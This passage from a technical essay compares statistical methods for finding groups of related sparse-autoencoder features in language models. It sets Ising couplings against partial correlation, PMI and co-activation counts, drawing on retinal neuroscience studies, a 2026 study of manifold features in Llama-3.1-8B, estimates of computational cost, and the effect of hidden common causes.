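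But the Ising model is wrong when causes combine in some other way. In the previous section's example, A and B fired with probability 0.5 whether one topic was present or both. The second topic had no further effect, so the topics' effects add neither in probability nor in log odds. Even with unlimited data, the logistic regression for A then produces another false link, giving B a log odds ratio of about 0.2.

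The example with additive log odds also has a correct link, between $T_1$ and $T_2$, that is easy to misread. The two topics occur independently, yet their conditional log odds ratio is −1.0 and their partial correlation is −0.08, because conditioning on a shared effect creates a dependence between its causes. Once we know that A and B fired, the presence of one topic explains it and makes the other less likely. The negative coupling does not mean that the topics replace each other, as Monday and Tuesday do.

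### Dependence that no pair reveals

Neither method detects the exclusive-or relation from the earlier example, where C fires when exactly one of A and B does. In the ±1 coding, $u_C = -u_A u_B$. Four of the eight patterns occur, each a quarter of the time, so the true entropy is 2 bits. Every pair is independent, so the Ising model that matches the pairs has no couplings and an entropy of 3 bits, as for three independent fair coin flips. A logistic regression of C on A and B has zero coefficients, but adding the product $u_A u_B$ as a predictor makes the prediction perfect.

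Exclusive-or is easier to detect when A and B are rare. If each fires on 1% of tokens, C fires almost every time either one does, and its correlation with each is 0.70.

Rare features can have a different three-way relation that pairwise statistics miss. Suppose three features each fire on 1% of tokens, and each pair fires together on 0.01%, exactly as independence predicts, but whenever any two fire, the third does too. In a million tokens, all three fire together 100 times, whereas independent features would do so once. Jaccard, PMI, partial correlation and Ising couplings do not detect this, because every pair looks like two unrelated features.

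Searching for such cases directly in a dictionary of 32,768 features would mean checking nearly six trillion triples. Dependence beyond pairs also doesn't require a contrived example. In *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, Leen and Shea-Brown (2015) found strong dependence of this kind in model neurons that share a fluctuating input and fire when their input crosses a threshold.

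### Ten cells in the retina

Much of the confidence in pairwise models goes back to an experiment on the retina. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 output cells of a salamander's retina while showing it films of natural scenes. They noted whether each cell fired in each 20-millisecond bin.

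The correlations between cells were small, with 90% of them between −0.02 and 0.1, but the group as a whole was far from independent. Ten of the 40 cells fired in the same bin several times a minute, while independent cells would have done so about once in three weeks.

To see how much of this structure comes from pairs, Schneidman and colleagues fitted Ising models to 250 groups of ten cells. Ten cells have 1,024 possible patterns, few enough to measure the true distribution from about an hour of recording. They scored each model by the fraction of the structure that it captured:

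$$G = \frac{S_{\text{ind}} - S_{\text{pair}}}{S_{\text{ind}} - S_{\text{true}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{ind}}$ is the entropy if the cells were independent, $S_{\text{pair}}$ is the entropy of the Ising model and $S_{\text{true}}$ is the entropy of the data. The score ranges from 0, if pairwise interactions explain none of the dependence between cells, to 1, if they explain all of it. It was about 0.9, with only 55 parameters per group. The result held for other films, for guinea pig retinas and for cortical neurons grown in a dish.

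The couplings also separated direct from indirect association. In one group, cells A and B had a correlation of 0.11, which is high for these data, but a coupling of only −0.02, meaning they had almost no direct effect on each other. Both were strongly coupled to a third cell C, at 0.52 and 0.70, so C's firing multiplied the odds of A firing by about 8 and of B firing by about 16. In another group, two cells had a positive coupling of 0.13 but a correlation near zero, because their couplings to a third cell had opposite signs and cancelled the direct association. Using raw correlations would have added a link between A and B and missed the one between the two cells in the second group.

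A coupling between two cells isn't necessarily a physical connection, because the Ising model describes the pattern of firing regardless of what produced it. The film, for example, was a shared input to all the cells. Schneidman and colleagues also tried a model in which each cell responds to the film independently. It captured less of the structure than the Ising model in 232 of the 250 groups.

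### Why small groups flatter the model

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, argue that scores like these are a poor guide to how well the model fits larger populations. When few cells fire in each bin, nearly every bin contains at most two spikes. A pairwise model matches the firing frequencies of single cells and pairs by construction, so its error will be small.

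For $n$ cells that each fire in a bin with average probability $p$, the structure that the independent model misses comes mainly from pairs and grows as $(np)^2$. The structure that the pairwise model misses comes mainly from triples and grows as $(np)^3$. The missed fraction is therefore

$$1 - G \approx c\,(n-2)\,p \qquad \text{when } np \text{ is much smaller than 1}$$

where $c$ depends on the correlations among pairs and triples but not on $n$ or $p$. This holds for almost any true distribution, including distributions with strong higher-order structure. A score near 1 in a small group therefore gives no information about larger ones until $n$ is well above $1/p$. By the estimate of Roudi and colleagues, $np$ was about 0.35 in the retina experiment.

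In an SAE, $np$ is the average number of features in the chosen set that are active on a token. At the average firing rate of 1/512, the crossover is at about 512 features. A set of 180 average features has the same $np$ as the ten retinal cells, and a set of twenty has an $np$ of 0.04. Reproducing the firing patterns of twenty such features is therefore a very weak test of an Ising model. The full dictionary has an $np$ of 64, far beyond the range where the formula guarantees a good fit.

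The guarantee also assumes that $c$ is not too large, but it might be too large for SAE features. If two features fire at average rates and each fires on half of the other's tokens, they co-activate 256 times as often as chance predicts. A pairwise model captures none of the structure in the three rare features that all fire whenever any two of them do, even though their $np$ is only 0.03. In simulations by Roudi and colleagues at low firing rates, the formula's median error was about 16%, but the error exceeded 60% in roughly a tenth of the runs. For strongly associated features, a good fit could therefore be more informative than $np$ alone suggests. One can check whether the guarantee applies by fitting groups of increasing size and seeing whether $1-G$ grows in proportion to $n-2$.

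The same analysis provides a test of whether an Ising model is worth fitting at all. In the regime of sparse firing and moderate correlations, the conditional log odds ratio is approximately

$$4J_{ij} \approx \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}$$

This is the pair's PMI, which takes one division to calculate. If a group's fitted couplings are all close to their PMI values, fitting the model has added almost no information beyond the counts. In the one-topic example, A and B have a PMI of 2.0 but a coupling of 0, because each fires with the topic 8.5 times as often as chance predicts. The gap is this large even though an average of only 0.22 of the three features are active per token.

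Small groups can be a better guide when each variable depends directly on only a few others. Roudi and colleagues note that if each cell interacts with only $K$ neighbours, the relevant quantity is $Kp$ rather than $np$, which stays the same as the population grows. With ten direct neighbours per feature and the same firing rate, $Kp$ would be 0.02 whatever the dictionary's size. Whether dictionary features have so few direct neighbours is unknown, and hubs almost certainly have many more.

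### Larger populations

Experiments on larger populations have largely confirmed the warning. Olsen and colleagues studied up to 100 neurons at a time in the cortex of freely moving rats. The score $G$ was about 0.8 for groups of 10 to 15 neurons, fell to about 0.2 at around 40 and then levelled off. At the firing rates they report, roughly five of the 40 neurons fired in each bin, far fewer than the 64 features active on a token.

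Some of the fall may come from how Olsen and colleagues measured the entropy of the data. They used the frequencies of the observed patterns, and 450,000 time bins cannot give an entropy above 18.8 bits however many neurons there are. Underestimating the true entropy lowers $G$. They report that limited data did not substantially affect their results, but the measured entropy stopped growing at about the size where the score levelled off.

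The Ising model performed better in Zanoci and colleagues' study of 92 neurons in the human cortex, where it explained 80% to 95% of the correlations, depending on sleep state and cell type. This may be partly because most of these neurons fired rarely, 65 of them in fewer than 3% of bins.

A pairwise model's good score may not mean that the underlying system has only pairwise interactions. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) argues that pairwise models approximate strongly coupled random networks surprisingly well, including networks with higher-order interactions. Pairwise models can therefore succeed regardless of the system's specific structure, either because firing is sparse and the group is small or, at the other extreme, because coupling is strong.

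*Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* reports that pairwise models of roughly 50 or more cortical neurons can predict a second state, absent from the recordings, in which up to 90% of the population is active for long periods. Sampling methods may get stuck in one state and give no sign of the other. *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2014) describes populations of about 100 retinal neurons with a model that constrains the distribution of the number of cells active at once as well as pairwise correlations. Di Carlo and colleagues modelled more than 1,000 neurons in the mouse hippocampus by matching the full distribution of activity along a few chosen directions, without fitting every pair.

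Couplings can still be useful for finding groups when the model fits poorly overall, because grouping features depends more on the ranking of the couplings than on the exact probability of every pattern. When Olsen and colleagues started with 20 neurons and added more, the strongest couplings among the original 20 mostly kept their order. Couplings were also larger on average between neurons in the same cortical area than between neurons in different areas, although the fit did not use the neurons' locations.

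Another way to handle scale is to match only the most informative pairs. Under the minimax entropy principle, which Carcamo and colleagues review, one fits a maximum-entropy model to each set of pairs of a given size and chooses the set whose model has the lowest entropy. The gap between a model's entropy and the true entropy measures the model's error, so the lowest-entropy model fits best.

If the chosen pairs form a tree, the problem has an exact solution. The best tree has the greatest total mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. O'Neill and colleagues also built their feature families from a spanning tree, but they weighted the links by conditional probability. If they had used mutual information instead, the tree would give the best Ising model without loops.

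*Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops* (Carcamo and Lynn, 2024) extends the exact solution to a class of graphs with loops. The algorithm starts with the most informative pair and repeatedly attaches a new variable to two that are already linked, choosing the attachment that lowers the entropy most. In simulated networks of up to 10,000 neurons, it recovered more than 75% of the true links. The paper also applies the algorithm to 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons each in the visual system of mice. The resulting graphs contained only 0.04% of all pairs but reduced the entropy by 10.9% compared with independent neurons, while random graphs of the same kind reduced it by 0.5%. The best trees, with half as many links, reduced it by about 9%.

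The fitted graphs also predicted correlations reasonably well between neurons connected only through one intermediate neuron, as they should if the association is indirect. The predictions became less accurate over longer paths, which implies that the graphs were missing many real dependences.

This method could in principle handle a dictionary of 32,768 features, since that is only about three times as many variables. Its graph can have at most $2n-3$ links among any $n$ features, so the full graph would have at most 65,533 links, about 0.012% of all pairs. That may be enough to outline the strongest relations, but it would break up densely connected groups. For example, a group of ten features that all depend directly on one another would keep at most 17 of its 45 links.

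## Ising couplings among dictionary features compared with other measures

In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising model to SAE features to find groups that jointly represent one continuous concept, such as temperature or colour. They call the smooth shape formed by a concept's activation vectors a manifold. They prefer couplings to raw counts for two reasons. A feature that fires on almost everything gets a large bias but only weak couplings, so it no longer dominates the results. Associations that run through a third feature also drop out if the fit includes that feature.

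### Capture, shattering and dilution

Suppose a concept's manifold lies in a subspace with $d$ dimensions. A circle has $d = 2$, and a sphere has $d = 3$. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent it:

- **Capture:** about $d$ features span the subspace, and all of them fire at every point of the manifold. Their strengths show where on the manifold the point lies.
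- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own small region, so only one or a few fire at any point. The number of features depends on the size of the manifold and can be far larger than $d$.
- **Dilution:** several features fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total is again much larger than $d$, often about ten times larger.

Capture, shattering and dilution each predict a different pattern of couplings. Under capture, the features fire together, so their couplings should be positive. Under shattering, they exclude one another, so their couplings should be negative. Dilution should produce a mixture, with positive couplings between features that cover the same region and negative couplings between features that cover different ones.

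Bhalla and colleagues summarise the pattern in a group $G$ of $n$ features by its signed cohesion, the average sign of its couplings:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j\,\in\,G}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ij})$$

Given a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, a group of about $d$ features counts as capture if $\rho \ge \tau$. A group with many more than $d$ features counts as shattering if $\rho \le -\tau$ and as dilution if $\rho$ lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.

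Three features that all fire together have a signed cohesion of +1, and seven weekday features that exclude one another have a signed cohesion of −1. If six features cover a circle of hues, and each has positive couplings with its two neighbours and negative couplings with the other three, then six of the 15 pairs are positive and nine are negative, so $\rho = -0.2$, which indicates dilution.

The score depends on the group's size as well as on how its features overlap. In a ring of $n$ features where only neighbours have positive couplings, $\rho = 4/(n-1) - 1$. With 20 features this is −0.79. At $\tau = 0.7$, the ring of 20 would count as shattering and the ring of six as dilution, although each feature overlaps two others in both rings.

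The score can also miss capture, because SAE activations are usually non-negative. Two always-active features can represent a whole circle only if it is far enough from the origin for both activations to stay positive. A circle centred on the origin needs at least three features. Suppose an SAE uses four, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. Features on different axes often fire together, which gives four positive couplings. Features at opposite ends of an axis never fire together, which gives two negative couplings. The signed cohesion is then 0.33, even though the four features span the circle's plane.

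Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture occurs if the dictionary contains $d$ features that span the manifold's subspace, the SAE reconstructs the manifold accurately, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2d-1)$ in absolute value. For a circle this limit is 1/3, so one pair of near-duplicates anywhere in the dictionary violates it. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised procedure that selects features one at a time.

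### From codes to candidate groups

The search for groups does not use any labels. It has four steps:

1. Convert each feature's activation to +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not.
2. Fit an Ising model by pseudo-likelihood, choosing the strength of the penalty with the extended BIC at $\gamma = 0.5$.
3. Build a graph whose link weights are the absolute couplings $|J_{ij}|$, and divide it with Louvain, a community detection algorithm.
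4. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on the activations of each group's features, and keep the group if the variance drops sharply after the first few components.

Step 3 uses the absolute values of the couplings, so features that exclude each other can be grouped together. The Monday and Tuesday features can end up in the same community even though they never fire on the same token. With signed couplings, a shattered concept would have no positive links to keep its features in one group.

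Step 2 follows IsingFit, a published method for binary data whose L1 penalty sets many couplings exactly to zero. But Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings with L-BFGS, an optimiser designed for smooth functions, and do not explain how they handle the L1 penalty's kink at zero. How they handle it affects the signed cohesion, since a zero coupling contributes nothing to the sum. If only ten of the 21 couplings among seven exclusive weekday features were non-zero, the group's score would be −0.48 instead of −1.

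Step 4 works poorly for a perfectly shattered group. Suppose each token that names a day activates exactly one of seven weekday features, and all seven fire equally often and with the same strength. The covariance matrix of their activations then has six equal non-zero eigenvalues, so PCA gives six equally important dimensions with no early drop in variance. The features' decoder directions may still lie near a plane, and projecting activation vectors onto that plane would show the circle of days.

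Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues found that, for the days and colours, projecting onto the subspace spanned by the features' directions showed the geometry more faithfully than using the raw feature activations as coordinates. A check based on that projection would probably work better for shattered groups.

### A test with 48 known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested the approach on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They built the data from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed all 48 in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each evaluation point was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They rescaled the shapes to the same average size so that large ones would not take up most of the dictionary.

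The experiment used TopK SAEs with 512 features, trained on two million points at nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25. Capture was the share of a shape's variance that could be reconstructed using only the features whose directions best explained the shape. It was highest at intermediate values of $k$.

The Ising couplings followed a similar pattern. When the features are sorted by shape, a successful fit shows strong couplings in blocks along the diagonal of the coupling matrix and weak ones elsewhere. The blocks were clearest for $k$ between about 8 and 16. They were weak at lower values, because single features served several shapes, and broke into fragments at higher values, because each shape had so many features.

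The middle range matches the number of dimensions required to represent the data. The 48 shapes occupy an average of about 2.6 dimensions each, so representing four at once takes about 10.5 active features. At $k = 3$ there are fewer active features than shapes. The Llama SAE has an average of 64 active features, but nobody knows how many concepts are present on a token or how many dimensions they occupy, so we cannot infer from the artificial data whether 64 is too few, too many or about right.

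The weak blocks at low $k$ also complicate the theory. Bhalla and colleagues expect both capture and shattering to produce well-defined communities, since all the couplings in a group have the same sign. But a shattered dictionary gives clear communities only if each feature serves a single concept, and in the artificial data the smallest values of $k$ produced features that mixed several shapes.

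A more serious limitation is that the shapes appear independently, apart from a correlation of −0.02 that comes from always choosing exactly four of the 48. Real concepts often appear together because they share a topic, and the main reason for using the Ising model is to separate those associations from the structure of a single concept. The artificial data do not test whether it can. A harder version would make some shapes tend to appear together, then check whether the couplings separate them when raw counts merge them.

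### Groups found in Llama-3.1-8B

For the real model, Bhalla and colleagues used prompts and texts covering nine concepts. These included 150 sentences giving a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and about 900 prompts containing colour codes. They recorded the activation vector at the last token of each and measured how many features an SAE needed to reconstruct each concept's manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as features were added well beyond the manifold's number of dimensions, then levelled off, which points to dilution.

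Temperature is an example of dilution. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire about its own research, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the range and a feature for extreme heat at the other. Each label describes its own region well, but neither shows that the two features belong to one scale.

Dilution is also the case where the couplings are least informative. Bhalla and colleagues report that its mix of positive and negative couplings does not produce well-defined communities, so they added the PCA check.

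Even so, in the BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, the search recovered the known concepts of temperature, colours and political bias as separate communities. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, whose features track the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

These examples are encouraging, but the paper does not report how many communities the search produced, how many passed the PCA check, or whether the other six concepts also appeared. Bhalla and colleagues describe the search as a way to generate hypotheses. They steered the model along the manifolds for temperature, age, years, colours and days, but did not test the uncertainty group this way.

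The paper also does not state how many tokens were used for the Ising fit on Llama, or whether the fit included all 32,768 features. The 500 million tokens it reports were used to train the SAE. The token count matters because it takes a lot of text to detect that rare features exclude one another. If two features each fire on one token in 512 and never together, it would take about 3.3 million tokens for a negative coupling between them to be accepted under the extended BIC. It would take fewer if another feature in the fit marked the contexts where either could fire. Without the token count, it is hard to tell whether a negative coupling is missing because the features do not exclude one another or because there was too little data.

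### Five measures on nine features

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures on nine features, three each for the concepts of colours, days and temperature. They had chosen these features in advance, using labelled examples. A good measure should give high values for the nine pairs of features that share a concept and low values for the 27 pairs that don't.

| Measure | Holds other features fixed | Result |
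|---|---|---|
| Ising coupling | Yes | Among the two clearest separations |
| Conditional co-activation probability | No | Among the two clearest separations |
| Pointwise mutual information | No | Less clear than the best two |
| Correlation of activation strengths | No | Did not recover the concepts |
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | No | Did not recover the concepts |

Despite its name, conditional co-activation is a marginal measure, since it ignores all features outside the pair.

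The comparison is a good reason not to rely on decoder directions, since they failed even with hand-picked features for three unrelated concepts. This agrees with the argument that features can cover different parts of a manifold without pointing in similar directions. Ordinary correlation may have failed partly because the maximum possible correlation between two features is low when one fires much more often than the other.

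The comparison gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, because both grouped the nine features correctly. Nine features can be divided into three groups of three in 280 ways, so a correct division is unlikely to be luck. But this division was easy to find, because days, colours and temperatures are different subjects, and a measure that detected only shared subject matter would also separate them. The hard cases in a full dictionary are features that share a subject but not a concept, and the comparison included none.

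The nine-feature comparison also doesn't test whether the Ising model can find groups of mutually exclusive features, where it should have its clearest advantage. Two features that never fire together have a conditional co-activation of zero, even if they represent neighbouring values of one concept. Conditional co-activation was high within each concept, so the chosen features must have fired together fairly often. The comparison therefore shows only that both measures can detect features that fire together.

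Bhalla and colleagues left partial correlation and the graphical lasso out of the five measures because they had ruled out Gaussian methods on theoretical grounds. SAE activations are mostly zero and usually non-negative, and TopK allows only a fixed number of nonzero activations per token. The Gaussian likelihood is therefore wrong, and a method based on it may not converge to the correct graph even with unlimited data.

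The argument is sound but incomplete, because it does not establish how large the errors are. Partial correlation recovered exactly the right graph in the one-topic example. In the earlier example where two topics added to the log odds, it left a false link of 0.033 where the true coupling was zero. That error could be harmless if the goal is to rank links and find groups. The Ising model also has a mismatch, since its guarantee requires every firing pattern to be possible and TopK rules some out. Only a direct comparison on the same features would show which mismatch does more harm.

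### Marginal measures in other studies

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) makes one such comparison for a different part of the language model. Xu adapted the Ising procedure to attention heads, which move information between tokens. Xu counted a head as on when its strongest attention weight exceeded that head's median, so every head was on for half of the 2,000 examples. Xu then grouped the heads by their couplings and compared the groups with labels for what each head attends to.

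The Ising groups agreed only modestly with the labels, scoring between 0.18 and 0.35 in two models of about a billion parameters each, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In a side comparison, Xu found that mutual information scored roughly twice as high as the Ising couplings. When every unit is on exactly half the time, the mutual information of a pair depends only on the size of its correlation. A marginal association therefore matched the labels better than a conditional one.

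This result may not carry over to SAE features. As Xu notes, splitting each head at its median removes units that are nearly always on, and the Ising model is partly meant to correct for such units. Dictionary features have very unequal firing rates, so the correction could matter more for them. The labels are also only a proxy for what the heads do.

Some researchers already group SAE features without conditioning on the other features. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores each pair of features by their mutual information divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. It keeps the top 1% of pairs as links, runs the Leiden community detection algorithm on the resulting graph, and discards communities with fewer than four features. In one dictionary this left 814 groups, which the researchers used to analyse training data.

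Mutual information is high for any strong dependence, positive or negative, so it can in principle detect exclusion, but it seldom does when the features are rare. If two features each fire on one text sample in 512 and share half of those samples, their normalised score is 0.36. If they never fire together, the score is 0.0003. A graph that keeps only the strongest 1% of pairs would almost certainly omit the second pair, so this method will mostly find features that combine or share a subject.

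### What each estimator costs

There is little evidence that one measure is more accurate than another, so the choice may depend on how much computation each requires. The table gives rough operation counts for 32,768 features and a million tokens, with 64 features active per token. The counts for iterative methods are based on 100 iterations at one penalty strength. The two screened versions keep 200 candidate neighbours per feature.

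| Estimator | Main work | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation counts, with phi, PMI or conditional probability | Add up active pairs | $2 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Nodewise lasso, screened | 32,768 small linear regressions | $10^{11}$ |
| Ising pseudo-likelihood, screened | 32,768 small logistic regressions | $3 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Partial correlation, no penalty | Invert one covariance matrix | $4 \times 10^{13}$ |
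| Ising pseudo-likelihood, all pairs | 32,768 full logistic regressions | $4 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Graphical lasso | About 100 matrix inversions | $4 \times 10^{15}$ |

Linear methods can process the individual tokens once to compute a covariance matrix, whereas logistic regression has to process them again in every round of fitting. Each round of the full Ising fit multiplies 64 million non-zero activations by the coefficients of all 32,768 regressions, then uses a similar calculation to find the direction in which to adjust the coefficients. Together, these two steps take about $4 \times 10^{12}$ operations per round.

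The full Ising fit therefore takes about 200,000 times as much computation as counting, but only about a tenth as much as the graphical lasso under these assumptions. Computation for the Ising fit grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while computation for the graphical lasso's matrix inversions does not, so the two methods would be roughly equal at ten million tokens. Trying several penalty strengths multiplies the computation for both.

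Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A full matrix of couplings takes 4.3 gigabytes in single precision. L-BFGS also stores its recent steps, typically ten, which adds about 20 more such matrices, or 86 gigabytes. Fitting the whole Llama dictionary is demanding but possible, so we cannot infer from the computing requirements alone whether Bhalla and colleagues used all the features. The models Xu studied had at most 256 attention heads, so Xu avoided this problem.

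Screening reduces time and memory by a large factor. But a screen based on correlation discards most mutually exclusive pairs, and negative couplings between such pairs are the part of the Ising model that counting cannot easily reproduce. Fitting the model after such a screen still takes more computation than simple counts, but loses part of its advantage over them.

### Grouping features during training instead

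Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping features after training possible but unreliable, because features that respond to several concepts blur the co-activation signal, and because the quality of the groups is limited by how well the SAE divided the manifold. They describe it as a workaround until SAEs are replaced by methods that treat whole manifolds as their basic units. Goodfire also doubts that processing SAE directions after training is the most efficient approach.

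Several of the same researchers have since developed an alternative. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions. In the simplest version, the encoder computes a coefficient for every direction, and only the $k$ blocks with the largest overall length stay active. The coefficients in an active block can take any value, positive or negative, so a block of two directions can cover a circle centred on the origin. A non-negative SAE needs at least three features to do this.

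On artificial mixtures of known shapes, the best-matching blocks explained 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK SAE. On the vision model DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had up to 16 available. In another vision model, InceptionV1, a single block covered curves of every orientation, while the features of an ordinary SAE each covered a narrow range.

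*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) lists the extra computation of an Ising fit as another drawback of regrouping. The paper also explains that the artificial comparison matched each block against the same number of the SAE's best directions. The 53% is therefore the score of a small set of SAE features, and a larger group recovered with the Ising model might do better. The block method has been tested mainly on images, so it is not yet known whether it would find the temperature or uncertainty groups in a language model.

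## Common inputs and hidden causes

Partial correlation and the Ising model both hold the rest of the dictionary fixed, but neither can hold fixed something that no feature records. Whether this matters depends on what a conditional link is supposed to show. The case for conditional methods goes roughly like this:

1. Members of a functional group depend on each other directly, while features that only share a topic depend on each other through something else.
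2. Holding all other features fixed removes the indirect dependence.
3. The links that remain therefore mark the groups.

Bhalla and colleagues come close to making this argument when they write that the Ising model factors out indirect correlations "by construction". But their example of an indirect link is a shared topic, which the model can factor out only if some feature tracks it.

### A hidden cause in Gaussian data

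The second premise is the easiest to test, because we can calculate exactly what an unmeasured cause leaves behind. Let $O$ stand for the observed variables and $H$ for the hidden ones, and divide the precision matrix of all of them into blocks. The block identity behind partial correlation then gives the precision matrix of the observed variables alone:

$$(\Sigma_{OO})^{-1} = \Theta_{OO} - \Theta_{OH}\,\Theta_{HH}^{-1}\,\Theta_{HO}$$

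*Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky, 2010) starts from this identity. The first term, $\Theta_{OO}$, contains the links that remain among the observed variables when the hidden ones are held fixed. The second term is the effect of omitting the hidden variables. Its rank is at most the number of hidden variables, so a few hidden causes produce a low-rank term. But it usually has few zeros, so the observed precision matrix can be dense even when $\Theta_{OO}$ is sparse.

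With a single hidden variable, let $b_i$ be the precision matrix entry that links it to feature $i$, and let $c$ be its diagonal entry. Leaving the variable out changes the entry for features $i$ and $j$ by $-b_i b_j/c$, so this term is added to the link between any two features that both depend on it.

The identity holds for any covariance matrix, including the one in the one-topic example, where topic T is the only connection between features A and B. In this example, $b$ is −14.5 for both features and $c$ is 25.3. If the dictionary has no feature for T, the entry for A and B changes from 0 to −8.3, the diagonal entries fall from 29.5 to 21.2, and the partial correlation rises from 0 to the raw correlation of 0.39.

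### A hidden cause in on/off data

The Ising model has the same problem. With T unmeasured, A and B fire together on 2.5% of tokens, each fires alone on 3.4%, and neither fires on 90.7%. Their log odds ratio is about 3.0, so the coupling is about 0.75 instead of 0. This error doesn't show up as a poor fit, because an Ising model can match any two-feature table exactly if all four cells are above zero.

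More features do not necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose each feature depends on a continuous hidden cause $y$ and on nothing else. With the states written as $u_i = \pm 1$, let the joint distribution be

$$P(u, y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i u_i + y\sum_i w_i u_i - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2\Big)$$

The loading $w_i$ measures how strongly the cause affects feature $i$. For a fixed $y$, each feature has log odds of $2(h_i + w_i y)$ and is independent of the others. To find the distribution of the features alone, we integrate over $y$. The integral of $\exp(ay - y^2/2)$ is proportional to $\exp(a^2/2)$, so with $a = \sum_i w_i u_i$,

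$$P(u) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i u_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i w_i u_i\Big)^2\Big) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i u_i + \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, u_i u_j\Big)$$

The squared terms drop out because $u_i^2 = 1$. The result is exactly an Ising model with couplings

$$J_{ij} = w_i w_j$$

Even with unlimited data, an Ising model can therefore fit perfectly and have a non-zero coupling for every pair of features when no two are directly linked. Nussbaum and Giesen (2019), in *Ising Models with Latent Conditional Gaussian Variables*, derive the general case, in which the coupling matrix is the sum of a matrix of direct links and a low-rank matrix from the hidden causes. The causes are called "conditional Gaussian" because $y$ has a Gaussian distribution for each fixed firing pattern, though not necessarily overall.

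With loadings of 0.86, this model reproduces the four percentages for A and B exactly. So the same percentages could come from an on/off topic, a continuous cause, or a dependence with no hidden cause.

Every Ising model can be rewritten with hidden causes in place of direct links. Adding a constant to the diagonal of $J$ does not change the distribution, because $u_i^2 = 1$. If the constant is large enough, the matrix becomes a sum of terms $w_i w_j$, one for each hidden cause. A perfect Ising fit therefore never rules out hidden causes, but we can ask how many the rewritten model needs.

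With one hidden cause of this kind, the product of the three couplings among any three features is $(w_1 w_2 w_3)^2$. This cannot be negative, so one such cause cannot make three features exclude each other. Seven day-of-the-week features with equal negative couplings would need six such causes. A shared topic is therefore a poor explanation for a group of mutually exclusive features. A hidden variable with seven states, one for each day the text might name, easily explains the day features.

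### What "direct" means for features

Two neurons can be linked directly by a synapse, but features of the same SAE have no such link on the same token. The encoder computes each feature's pre-activation from the activation vector $x$, and one feature's activation doesn't affect another's, except that features compete for a limited number of places under rules such as TopK. Editing the sparse code to switch on the Monday feature would not change the Tuesday feature on that token.

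All the dependence between such features therefore comes from a common input, $x$. If we held $x$ fixed, every feature would be constant and no dependence would remain. So the first premise can only mean that members of a group remain associated when we hold a particular list of other features fixed, not that they act on one another. Whether two features remain associated depends on the list, so adding features to the dictionary can remove a link between them even if the language model doesn't change.

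The test by Bhalla and colleagues on 48 artificial shapes illustrates this. The features' firing depended on which shapes were present in a data point and where on each shape the point lay, and neither was measured. Apart from TopK competition, features of the same circle could be coupled only because they responded to that circle. So where the method recovered the shapes, it did so by detecting hidden shared causes, not by removing them.

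When we look for families of features, a shared cause may be what we want to find. Temperature features belong together because the model represents a temperature and each feature responds to part of its range. The topic of football is also a shared cause, but we don't want to merge a hundred features into one group because they share it. A useful method has to group features that represent the same concept without also grouping those that only share a topic.

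### Which shared causes survive conditioning

The formulas treat a concept and a topic the same way, but conditioning affects narrow causes differently from broad ones. When a cause drives many features, conditioning a pair of them on the rest approximates conditioning on the cause. In the one-topic example with T unmeasured, the partial correlation of A and B is 0.39 when there are no other features. Adding features that respond to the topic exactly as A and B do lowers it to 0.28 with one, 0.08 with ten and 0.01 with 98.

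With ten other features, the remaining association between A and B depends on how many of the ten are active:

| Other features active | Share of tokens | Log odds ratio of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 0.26 |
| One | 8.3% | 2.90 |
| Two | 0.8% | 1.40 |
| Three or more | 9.5% | 0.03 or less |

The topic is almost certainly absent if none of the ten is active, and almost certainly present if three or more are. A and B are nearly independent in both cases. They remain strongly associated only when one or two of the ten are active, which leaves the topic uncertain.

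Conditioning on the other features weakens the links between features that share a hidden cause, and it weakens them more when the cause drives many features. A cause that drives hundreds of features leaves many weak links, most of which a sparsity penalty should remove, while a cause that drives only three leaves strong ones. This is a better argument for conditional methods than one that requires group members to depend on each other directly. It also explains why a conditional graph might show small families of features inside a large topic.

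However, the number of features a cause drives depends on the dictionary as well as on the cause. A topic that drives only three features will look like a concept. If a concept is represented by a hundred features that all fire together, the links between them will fade, as they do for a topic. If the hundred features instead cover different parts of the concept's range, neighbouring ones may keep their links, because few others respond to the same part.

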